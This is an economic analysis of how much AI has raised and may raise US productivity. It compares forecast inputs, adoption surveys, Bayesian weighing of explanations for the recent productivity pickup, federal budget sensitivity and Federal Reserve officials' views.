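The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu used this formula in 2024, as did Aghion and Bunel in *AI and Growth*. The two estimates differ by a factor of ten. The inputs below come from MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator that lets readers enter their own.

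| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those worth handing to AI | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Labor cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labor's share of value | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| **TFP gain over ten years** | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10 |
| **TFP gain per year** | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | 10 |

Exposure accounts for almost half of the gap between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's on a logarithmic scale, and profitability for a third. Acemoglu's exposure figure of 20% comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who counted tasks that a language model could speed up considerably. Aghion and Bunel's 60% comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who looked at the abilities that jobs require. The 60% is a share of tasks, which Aghion and Bunel assume is close to the share of GDP.

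To estimate the share of tasks in which using AI would be profitable, Acemoglu used a finding by Svanberg and colleagues that AI would pay for itself in 23% of American tasks involving computer vision. Aghion and Bunel object that this assumes AI's cost stays the same for a decade and covers only image recognition. Svanberg and colleagues project that after ten years the share would be about 50% if computing costs fall 22% a year, and about 80% if they halve every year.

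The estimates of cost savings come from a few early experiments. Acemoglu averaged two results, a 14% gain among customer-service workers and a 40% gain among professionals using ChatGPT. Aghion and Bunel added a 56% gain among programmers and used the roughly 25% gain that the customer-service workers reached after a few months. Acemoglu had left out the programming experiment because it tested too narrow a task.

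### What newer evidence suggests for each input

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of formula with more recent inputs. The Anthropic Institute published the paper, and Anthropic gains from high expectations of AI, but the paper's starting values are fairly cautious.

For exposure, they use a measure of the tasks people were using Claude for at work in late 2025. It covers 14% of the economy's tasks, even though it counts assistance at half weight and tasks for which Claude was rarely used at zero. Acemoglu's 20% for a whole decade therefore looks low. Aghion and Bunel's 60% is close to the 62% of American workers in management, professional, sales and office jobs, so it assumes that AI eventually reaches nearly all office work. These estimates depend heavily on what researchers count as exposed. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's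 *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), for example, counts a job as exposed only if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities.

Falling prices also support the higher estimate of profitability. Zhu's quality-adjusted price index fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, faster than the 22% used in Aghion and Bunel's figure. However, the index was flat in the first half of 2026.

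The cost saving has changed least. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI currently cuts the cost of a task by 26% to 36%, based on field trials and results at leading firms. They did not rely on another study, based on conversations with Claude, that implied a saving of about 80%.

Overall, the newer inputs are closer to Aghion and Bunel's than to Acemoglu's, and other forecasts mostly fall between the two. In the speech *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) cited an estimate of 0.3 to 0.9 points of TFP growth a year. According to BMO, Anthropic lowered its estimate for labor productivity in early 2026 from 1.8 points a year to between 1.0 and 1.2, while most private-sector economists expect 0.1 to 0.3.

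The formula leaves out AI's effect on research, so Aghion and Bunel say their estimate of 0.68 points may be a lower bound, though they also warn that a few dominant AI companies could hold back growth. Korinek and colleagues include research in their model and find a small effect by 2030, because laboratories still need physical work that AI can't speed up. Their model omits some ways faster research could speed up automation, so they think the true effect is probably larger.

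### How many firms use AI, and how much

The Census Bureau's business survey originally asked firms whether they had used AI to produce goods or services. The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026). In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, and the share jumped to about 17%. It was 24.6% by October 4, 2026 and 25.0% by November 1, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of the results kept by the consultancy Kent Applied.

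The bureau changed the question again between those last two dates, when an executive order led it to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The new wording seems to have made little difference so far, but a chart that joins all three versions of the question would show a false jump in late 2025. AI use also varies with firm size. About 41% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI in the surveys up to early October 2026, compared with 23% of those with one to four.

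Firms have predicted their own adoption fairly well. The Federal Reserve (2026) noted that about 9% of firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and that adoption had reached that level by the end of June. From December 2025 to May 2026, between 20% and 23% expected to be using it within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share using it reached 21.7% in late June and 23.8% in September.

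Other measures of AI use are much higher. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights firms by employment, which raises the share from 18% to 32%. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025. More than half of the payments company Ramp's customers paid for AI in September 2026, according to spending data reported in the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI.

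| Source | What it counts | Date | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kent Applied, from Census data | US firms | November 1, 2026 | 25% |
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | US firms, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Allen | US workers using generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |
| FRED Blog | Ramp customers paying an AI company | September 2026 | Over 50% |
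| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries, according to executives | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% |

The formula requires the share of work that AI does, which none of these figures measures. Executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. If the 41% of American workers who used generative AI also averaged 1.5 hours, they would have used it for about 1.5% of all working time, assuming a 40-hour week. Korinek and colleagues reach almost the same number, 1.4% of all work, by estimating that AI is in use for 10% of the work in the 14% of tasks that it affects. Their 10% is partly a guess, since they start from the Census figures and reduce them because firms that adopt AI use it for only some of their work.

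Hours of use also become a worse measure as AI agents improve. Someone can spend ten minutes giving an agent instructions and leave it to work all afternoon. Spending on AI would capture that work better, but the Ramp index records only whether a company pays, not how much.

### What AI has probably added so far

With Korinek and colleagues' inputs for mid-2026, the formula gives a total TFP gain of

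$$0.6 \times 0.14 \times 0.10 \times (0.30 \text{ to } 0.45) \approx 0.25\% \text{ to } 0.38\%$$

where the last input is the cost saving in logarithms. That is already around half of what Acemoglu expected over a decade. The long-run rule of thumb, which divides by labor's share, turns it into a labor productivity gain of 0.4% to 0.6%.

Furman's estimate of half a percentage point since 2019 falls in the same range. 冯 reports it as a cumulative figure, next to average labor productivity growth of 2.1% a year. That growth adds up to about 14% over the period, so AI's share of it is about one twenty-eighth. If the figure were half a point a year, AI would account for nearly all of the increase from the 1.5% annual growth of the previous business cycle. Furman gave no calculation and may have had the same adoption surveys in mind, so his figure is only a weak check on the formula.

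A gain this small also fits what executives report. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89% said AI had not affected their firm's sales per employee over the past three years. If a tenth of firms had gained 5% and the rest nothing, the average gain would be 0.5%. Between November 2025 and February 2026, 95.7% of American firms also told the Census Bureau that AI had not changed their employment, and slightly more reported increases than cuts.

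Expectations are higher. American executives predict that AI will raise their firms' productivity by 2.25% over the next three years, or about 0.75 percentage points a year. Furman's preferred forecast is that labor productivity growth will rise from 1.5% to about 2.5%, far below the 10% a year that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

### Which effects the data could show

Korinek and colleagues describe three scenarios for 2030, without saying how likely each one is. Their rows in the table show average growth from mid-2026 to the start of 2030, minus a rough allowance for what AI has already added. The last column uses the earlier calculation to estimate how long each effect would take to show up in quarterly labor productivity.

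| Assumption | TFP, points a year | Labor productivity, points a year | Wait for an even chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | 0.1 | Over 300 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 0.1 | 0.3 | About 50 years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7 | 1.1 | Almost 4 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 0.8 | 2 | About a year |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 3.5 | 8 | One quarter |

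An effect of 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points a year is therefore too small to detect in labor productivity or in the TFP measures. An effect of two points a year would be hard to miss in any of the three.

In the scenarios, labor productivity rises more than twice as much as TFP, because automation replaces paid hours with capital even when it reduces costs only slightly. If AI automates a lot of work, the effect should appear first in labor productivity.

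Current data are almost no help in predicting which scenario is coming, because all three start from the same levels of exposure and adoption in mid-2026 and nearly all of the difference between them appears after 2027. Weak TFP in 2026 rules out a large effect now, but forecasters should expect it even if the extreme scenario is coming.

### Fast capability growth and flat TFP

AI capability is growing much faster than anything in the productivity figures. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that AI can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. The limit was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours for public models.

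At that pace, task length grows tenfold in a year. The share of American firms using AI rose from 17% to 25% over roughly the same year, an increase of less than half. Carollo and colleagues also think it is hard to translate measured capabilities into real-world productivity. In the formula, longer tasks raise exposure and perhaps the saving per task, but neither can exceed 100%, and the result is multiplied by how much firms actually use AI. AI is involved in about 1.4% of work, so the gain in TFP would be less than 1% even if AI did that work for free.

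Slow steps hold back whole processes too. Suppose an insurer needs 100 hours of work to settle a batch of claims, with 30 hours for reading and writing and 70 for phone calls, inspections and approvals. If AI does the reading and writing ten times faster, the total falls to 73 hours, and output per hour rises 37%. If AI then becomes ten times faster again, the total falls only to 70.3 hours, and output per hour rises about another 4%. To get much more, the insurer has to speed up the inspections and approvals. Korinek and colleagues build this into their model by assuming that tasks complement one another, so the work that AI can't do takes up a growing share of costs.

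Many firms have hardly begun to change the other steps, a reorganization that the statistics mostly don't record as investment. Barr said in February 2026 that most businesses using AI were still experimenting or running pilots, and that some had given up. He also described a Federal Reserve project in which AI halved the time needed to update hundreds of databases, and he thought many businesses were seeing similar successes. Such a saving is large for the people doing the work, but it barely changes an organization's output if its other work goes on as before.

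History is of little help in dating the next stage, because the date depends on when the count starts. Aghion and Bunel put electricity's lag at about thirty years and apply it to AI from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s, so they expect AI's effects within a few years. If the same lag began with ChatGPT's release, it would end in the early 2050s.

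## Weighing the measures in a forecast

A forecaster should first write down what the forecast is for, because no productivity measure is best for every purpose.

| Purpose | Best measure | Period | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes and tax revenue | Labor productivity, together with hours | Since the end of 2019 | Revisions to output and hours |
| How much AI equipment and software firms are adding | Capital deepening | Latest year | Slow hiring raises it too |
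| Lasting gains in efficiency | Utilization-adjusted TFP | Average of three years or more | The utilization estimate |
| How far AI has entered production | Surveys of AI use, plus TFP by industry | Two years or more | Crude questions, few industries |

A budget forecaster can use labor productivity without working out how much of its growth came from machines or effort. The forecaster also needs a forecast of hours, because if output per hour rises 2% while hours fall 2%, total output stays about the same. The average since early 2023 (0.7% a year, or 0.9% with half the utilization adjustment) is a much better guide to lasting efficiency growth than the latest year's -0.4%.

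### Five explanations of the pickup

Labor productivity has grown 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, against 1.5% in the previous business cycle. There are several possible explanations. Firms may have reduced surplus staff and worked the rest harder, or become more efficient for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the wave of new businesses after the pandemic. They may have bought AI equipment that adds to output only what it costs to use. AI may also have made firms more efficient, either in ways the statistics already record or with the gain hidden because staff spent a lot of time on preparation that statisticians don't count as output.

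| Explanation | Labor productivity | Raw TFP | Utilization-adjusted TFP | Industries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclical hours and effort | Grows faster for a few years, then slows | Same | Flat, if the adjustment works | Biggest gains where firms kept most surplus staff |
| Efficiency gains unrelated to AI | Faster, and lasts | Faster | Faster | No link with AI use |
| AI investment without efficiency gains | Faster by the amount of capital deepening | Flat, or lower while equipment sits idle | Flat or lower | Gains in the industries that own the equipment |
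| AI gains already measured | Faster | Faster | Faster | Biggest gains in heavy users of AI |
| AI gains hidden by unrecorded investment | Slower than the truth at first | Too low at first, too high later | Too low at first, too high later | Heavy users lag, then pull ahead |

Hidden gains can't explain the pickup on their own, because unrecorded investment lowers all three measures while it is growing. If it is growing now, true productivity growth is even faster than the recorded 2.3%.

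Efficiency gains unrelated to AI affect all three measures in the same way as AI gains already measured, so only timing and industry patterns can distinguish them, however many years of national data accumulate. Cyclical effort and AI investment both leave adjusted TFP flat. Raw TFP should distinguish them, but slow hiring alone raises capital per hour, so a firm that lets surplus staff go also shows some capital deepening. For several years, a failed AI investment looks much like a successful one that still needs reorganization.

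### One set of data behind three measures

Labor productivity, raw TFP and adjusted TFP all start from the same output and hours, so an error in output growth moves all three by the same amount.

In the San Francisco Fed's four quarters to mid-2026, the correlation between any two of the measures is between 0.92 and 0.96. Four quarters are too few to estimate a correlation well, but the closeness is no surprise. When $n$ equally noisy measures have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, they hold as much information as

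$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With three measures and a correlation of 0.95, that comes to 1.03. Somebody who sees strong growth in all three has learned barely more than somebody who saw one.

The two TFP measures add information because calculating what they subtract requires other data: investment for capital deepening, and hours per worker for utilization. So it makes sense to score the evidence in three groups: how fast labor productivity has grown, how that growth splits into parts, and when and in which industries it occurred.

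### A worked update

Bayes' rule says how far evidence should move a belief. Multiply the probability of each explanation before the evidence (the prior, $P_i$) by the probability of seeing that evidence if the explanation is right (the likelihood, $L_i$), then rescale so that the results add up to one:

$$P(i \mid \text{evidence}) = \frac{P_i\,L_i}{\sum_j P_j\,L_j}$$

The priors and likelihoods below are illustrative judgments. Each explanation is a claim about the largest single cause of the pickup, so only one can be right.

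| Explanation | Prior | Speed of growth | Split of growth | Dates and industries | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclical hours and effort | 35% | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 45% |
| Efficiency gains unrelated to AI | 25% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 32% |
| AI investment without efficiency gains | 15% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 12% |
| AI gains already measured | 10% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 4% |
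| AI gains hidden by unrecorded investment | 15% | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 8% |

For the cyclical explanation, 0.35 × 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.50 is about 0.026. The products for all five explanations add up to 0.0585, so the cyclical explanation's share is about 45%.

The scores in the "speed of growth" column reflect a pickup that has lasted a little over four years, with 2.4% growth over the year to the third quarter of 2026. That counts against the cyclical explanation because firms should have run out of surplus staff by now. The "split of growth" scores reflect that capital and utilization supplied most of the acceleration since 2023 and adjusted TFP little of it, which fits AI investment best. The scores in the last column reflect the start of the pickup in mid-2022, before firms used much AI, and the mostly weak links between AI use and industry growth. AI would score lower there if the sectors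 that use it most had not led TFP growth in 2025.

The likelihoods for efficiency gains with and without AI are necessarily identical in the first two evidence columns, so the difference between 32% and 4% comes entirely from the priors and from the evidence on dates and industries.

Counting the same evidence twice distorts the forecast. If the forecaster treats weak raw TFP and weak adjusted TFP as separate findings and applies the "split of growth" column twice, the probability of efficiency gains unrelated to AI drops from 32% to 19%, and the probability of the cyclical explanation rises to 54%, without any new information.

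The result also depends on the utilization estimate. If that estimate is about double the true figure, the split fits both kinds of efficiency gain better. Raising the likelihood for each in that column from 0.25 to 0.40 makes efficiency gains unrelated to AI the leading explanation, at 42% against 37% for the cyclical one.

### Readers who start from different odds

An AI optimist might start with 35% on measured AI gains, 25% on hidden gains, 20% on AI investment, and 10% each on cyclical effort and efficiency gains unrelated to AI. A skeptic might start with 60% on cyclical effort, 25% on efficiency gains unrelated to AI, 8% on AI investment, 5% on hidden gains and 2% on measured AI gains. Both use the same likelihoods.

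| | Middle reader | Optimist | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some form of AI is the main cause, before | 40% | 80% | 15% |
| Some form of AI is the main cause, after | 23% | 62% | 8% |
| Labor productivity growth over the next five years | 1.8% | 2.1% | 1.7% |

The evidence cuts each reader's odds on AI by a bit more than half, so the optimist and the skeptic still disagree widely. Given these likelihoods, a forecaster who is nearly certain either way is relying mostly on something other than productivity data.

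The last row uses annual labor productivity growth of 1.4% if the pickup was cyclical, 1.8% if it came from AI investment, 2.2% if it came from efficiency gains unrelated to AI, 2.4% if it came from measured AI gains and 2.6% if it came from hidden ones. The optimist's and skeptic's growth forecasts differ much less than their beliefs about AI, because efficiency gains last even when AI didn't cause them, while a pickup from AI investment alone may fade. The 0.4-point difference between their forecasts is still worth around $1 trillion to the federal budget over ten years.

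### Why the 57% and the 21% have no useful average

The San Francisco Fed's regime-switching model put the chance that the US is in a fast-growth period at 57% using labor productivity and 21% using adjusted TFP. Averaging them to 39% doesn't give a meaningful probability because they measure different things. New equipment can speed up growth in output per hour while growth in efficiency stays slow.

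If we assume that labor productivity is in a fast period whenever TFP is, there is a 21% chance that both are growing fast, a 36% chance that only labor productivity is, and a 43% chance that neither is. These probabilities are approximate because the economists ran the model separately on each series.

Averaging the two numbers would be wrong even if they estimated the same probability from independent data. Each already includes a prior, so the correct method is to multiply their odds and divide by the prior odds, which counts the prior only once. With a prior of 50%, the combined probability is 26%. With a prior of 20%, it is 59%, higher than either number, because 21% is then almost the same as the prior and 57% is strong evidence for a boom.

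St. Louis Fed president Musalem (2026) cites a third estimate in *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*. His staff used a different regime-switching method and got 25% for the first quarter of 2026. This doesn't confirm the 21%, since both estimates rely on much of the same national data.

### What a wrong forecast costs

Luck warns in a CSIS analysis that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) put an AI productivity gain into its baseline for the first time in February 2026. The gain is small, at 0.1 percentage points a year from 2026 to 2036 according to AEI, a Washington think tank. That adds up to the 1% increase in output by 2036 that Bove (2026) reports in *Trump’s immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce*. The gain is also close to what Acemoglu's cautious inputs imply. In an economic forecast dated January, CBO (2026)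 had already credited generative AI with supporting growth in 2027 and 2028.

In its February outlook, CBO (2026) lists AI among several forces that roughly offset one another, including slow growth of the labor supply. It projects that federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 120% in 2036. The forecast uses data available on December 3, 2025, before large corrections to hours and output raised estimates of recent productivity growth. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) shows potential output growing 2.1% a year until 2030 and 1.8% after that because productivity slows, so CBO isn't assuming that the recent pace will last a decade.

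The $300 billion rule comes from CBO's sensitivity tests. CBO (2024) estimated that productivity growth 0.1 percentage points slower every year would add $304 billion to deficits over 2025–2034, and that faster growth would reduce them by about as much. In the 2026 edition, *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget*, which covers 2027–2036, the effects of the four scenarios range from $166 billion to $379 billion, about 17% more at each end than in 2024. If the effect of the productivity scenario grew in proportion, it is now about $355 billion, which is 1.5% of the $24.4 trillion in deficits that CBO projects and roughly equal to the effect of CBO's AI assumption.

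Luck's $2.2 trillion figure is for a full reversal of the labor-driven part of the pickup. Under CBO's rule of $300 billion per 0.1 points, that corresponds to productivity growth more than 0.7 points below CBO's forecast every year. CBO found the rule reliable only for differences of up to 0.5 points, so the $2.2 trillion is an extrapolation. Luck's $1.1 trillion figure, for a half reversal, corresponds to a difference within that range.

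The effect of a reversal on deficits depends on how it happens. CBO's rule reflects lost output, with GDP ending up 1.4% lower in its 2024 scenario. If productivity falls back because firms start hiring again, as in Luck's account, hours rise and output needn't fall. CBO estimates that 0.1 points of faster labor force growth cuts deficits by $142 billion over ten years. At that rate, offsetting 0.7 points of lost productivity growth with an equal increase in labor force growth would reduce the added deficits from $2.2 trillion to about $1.2 trillion, though CBO warns that such effects interact and can't just be added together.

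The Treasury would fare worse if firms ran out of surplus staff to shed, productivity growth returned to its old pace, and hours stayed flat because fewer immigrants arrived and the population aged. Output growth would then slow by as much as productivity growth did.

Confusingly, $2.2 trillion is also an estimate of how much AI could *reduce* deficits. Bove (2026) reports it in *AI could wipe $2.2 trillion off the national debt*, along with forces that could undo the savings, such as longer lives, a shrinking labor force and an AI arms race. The article is based on Brookings' *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (2026).

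The labor force again makes a large difference in Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026). In its scenario of rapid productivity growth with full employment, debt is 100.3% of GDP in 2035, about the same as today. If AI also pushes many people out of the labor force and the government pays each of them $5,500 a year, debt rises to about 108%. A budget forecaster who looks only at output per hour would miss that difference.

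### How Federal Reserve officials have weighed the evidence

Many observers expect productivity to keep growing fast, which could ease inflation and let the Fed lower interest rates. Fed officials differ over which evidence to trust in judging whether faster productivity growth will have that effect on inflation.

In May, Musalem, who calls himself an AI optimist, argued against acting on that view. He wants evidence stronger than a 25% probability, and he thinks cutting rates too late is easier to fix than cutting too early. If the Fed waits and the productivity gains arrive, it can cut then, but if it cuts early and they don't arrive, inflation stays high and people may stop believing that it will come down. He points to the 1970s, when policymakers overestimated productivity growth and inflation took hold.

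He also explains why a lasting productivity boom might call for higher interest rates. A brief gain mostly lowers costs, which reduces inflation. When people expect a gain to last, households borrow against higher future income and firms invest more, so demand can exceed supply. He thinks the recovery so far is unlikely to be very persistent, which by that logic would argue for somewhat lower rates. But he responds that AI is already raising demand, through data centers and share prices, ahead of any extra supply.

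He described a slowdown from 1.6% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.8% in the first quarter of 2026, but the revised figures show a slight acceleration.

Mary Daly drew a different lesson from the past in her February San Francisco Fed speech. She said the aggregate data won't contain all the answers, and that officials should look at detailed data and talk to businesses, which experiment long before the totals move. By November, she was describing the economy as in "a technology-driven growth boom". That is a claim about growth more than productivity, since spending on data centers raises growth whether or not anyone becomes more efficient.

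Daly and Musalem both cite the 1990s, and their accounts are compatible. The Fed under Greenspan held off on raising rates, but Musalem adds that it didn't cut them to accommodate the boom either. It kept its policy rate above 5%, or more than 3% after inflation, and cut in 1998 because of a financial crisis. The Greenspan precedent therefore supports patience more than rate cuts.

### Observations that should move a forecast

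Deciding in advance how much a future release should count makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. The table starts from the middle reader, who gives a 23% chance that some form of AI is the main cause and forecasts 1.8% labor productivity growth. Each row applies on its own.

| Expected | Observation | Chance that AI is the main cause | Growth forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2027 | Over the year to mid-2027, estimated utilization falls by 1% and labor productivity still grows 2% or more | 21% | 2.0% |
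| August 2027 | Over the same year, hours grow more than 1% and labor productivity grows less than 1.5% | 12% | 1.6% |
| November 2027 | Average TFP growth in 2026 is at least 2 points higher in the three sectors that use AI most than in the three that use it least | 43% | 2.0% |
| November 2027 | The lead is smaller than 2 points, or there is none | 21% | 1.8% |

The first row assumes the result is three times as likely if efficiency gains are real, with or without AI, and twice as likely if gains have been hidden and are starting to appear. That result raises the growth forecast but barely changes the chance that AI is behind the gains, because a national total can't show where an efficiency gain came from. The second row assumes the result is three times as likely if the pickup was cyclical.

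The industry rows are based on the spread of TFP growth across industries in 2025. By luck, the three high-use sectors would lead by 2 points or more about 8% of the time. If AI had caused most of the pickup, they would do so about half the time, six times as often. Hidden gains beginning to show are assumed to make such a lead three times as likely as it would be by luck. The absence of a lead is much weaker evidence than a lead, since it is the usual result in noisy data.

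Some releases should barely change a forecaster's odds that AI is raising productivity. In early 2027 the Bureau of Labor Statistics will probably correct its hours data against tax records again. If that raises recent productivity growth by 0.2 percentage points, all three measures will improve together, and a forecaster might add 0.1 points to the growth forecast and leave the odds on the five explanations unchanged. The bureau's annual TFP estimate for 2026, probably due in March 2027, will use mostly the same output and hours data as the quarterly figures. CBO's next AI assumption will be another interpretation of existing data.

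A much larger AI effect would show up sooner. If the trend is still 2.3% a year and quarterly noise is as large as it was in 2013–2019, labor productivity has about a 6% chance of growing more than 4% over the four quarters of 2027. If AI adds two points a year, the chance is about 60%. A forecaster who now gives that scenario a 5% chance should raise it to about a third if the figure published in early 2028 is above 4% and the economy isn't rebounding from a recession.
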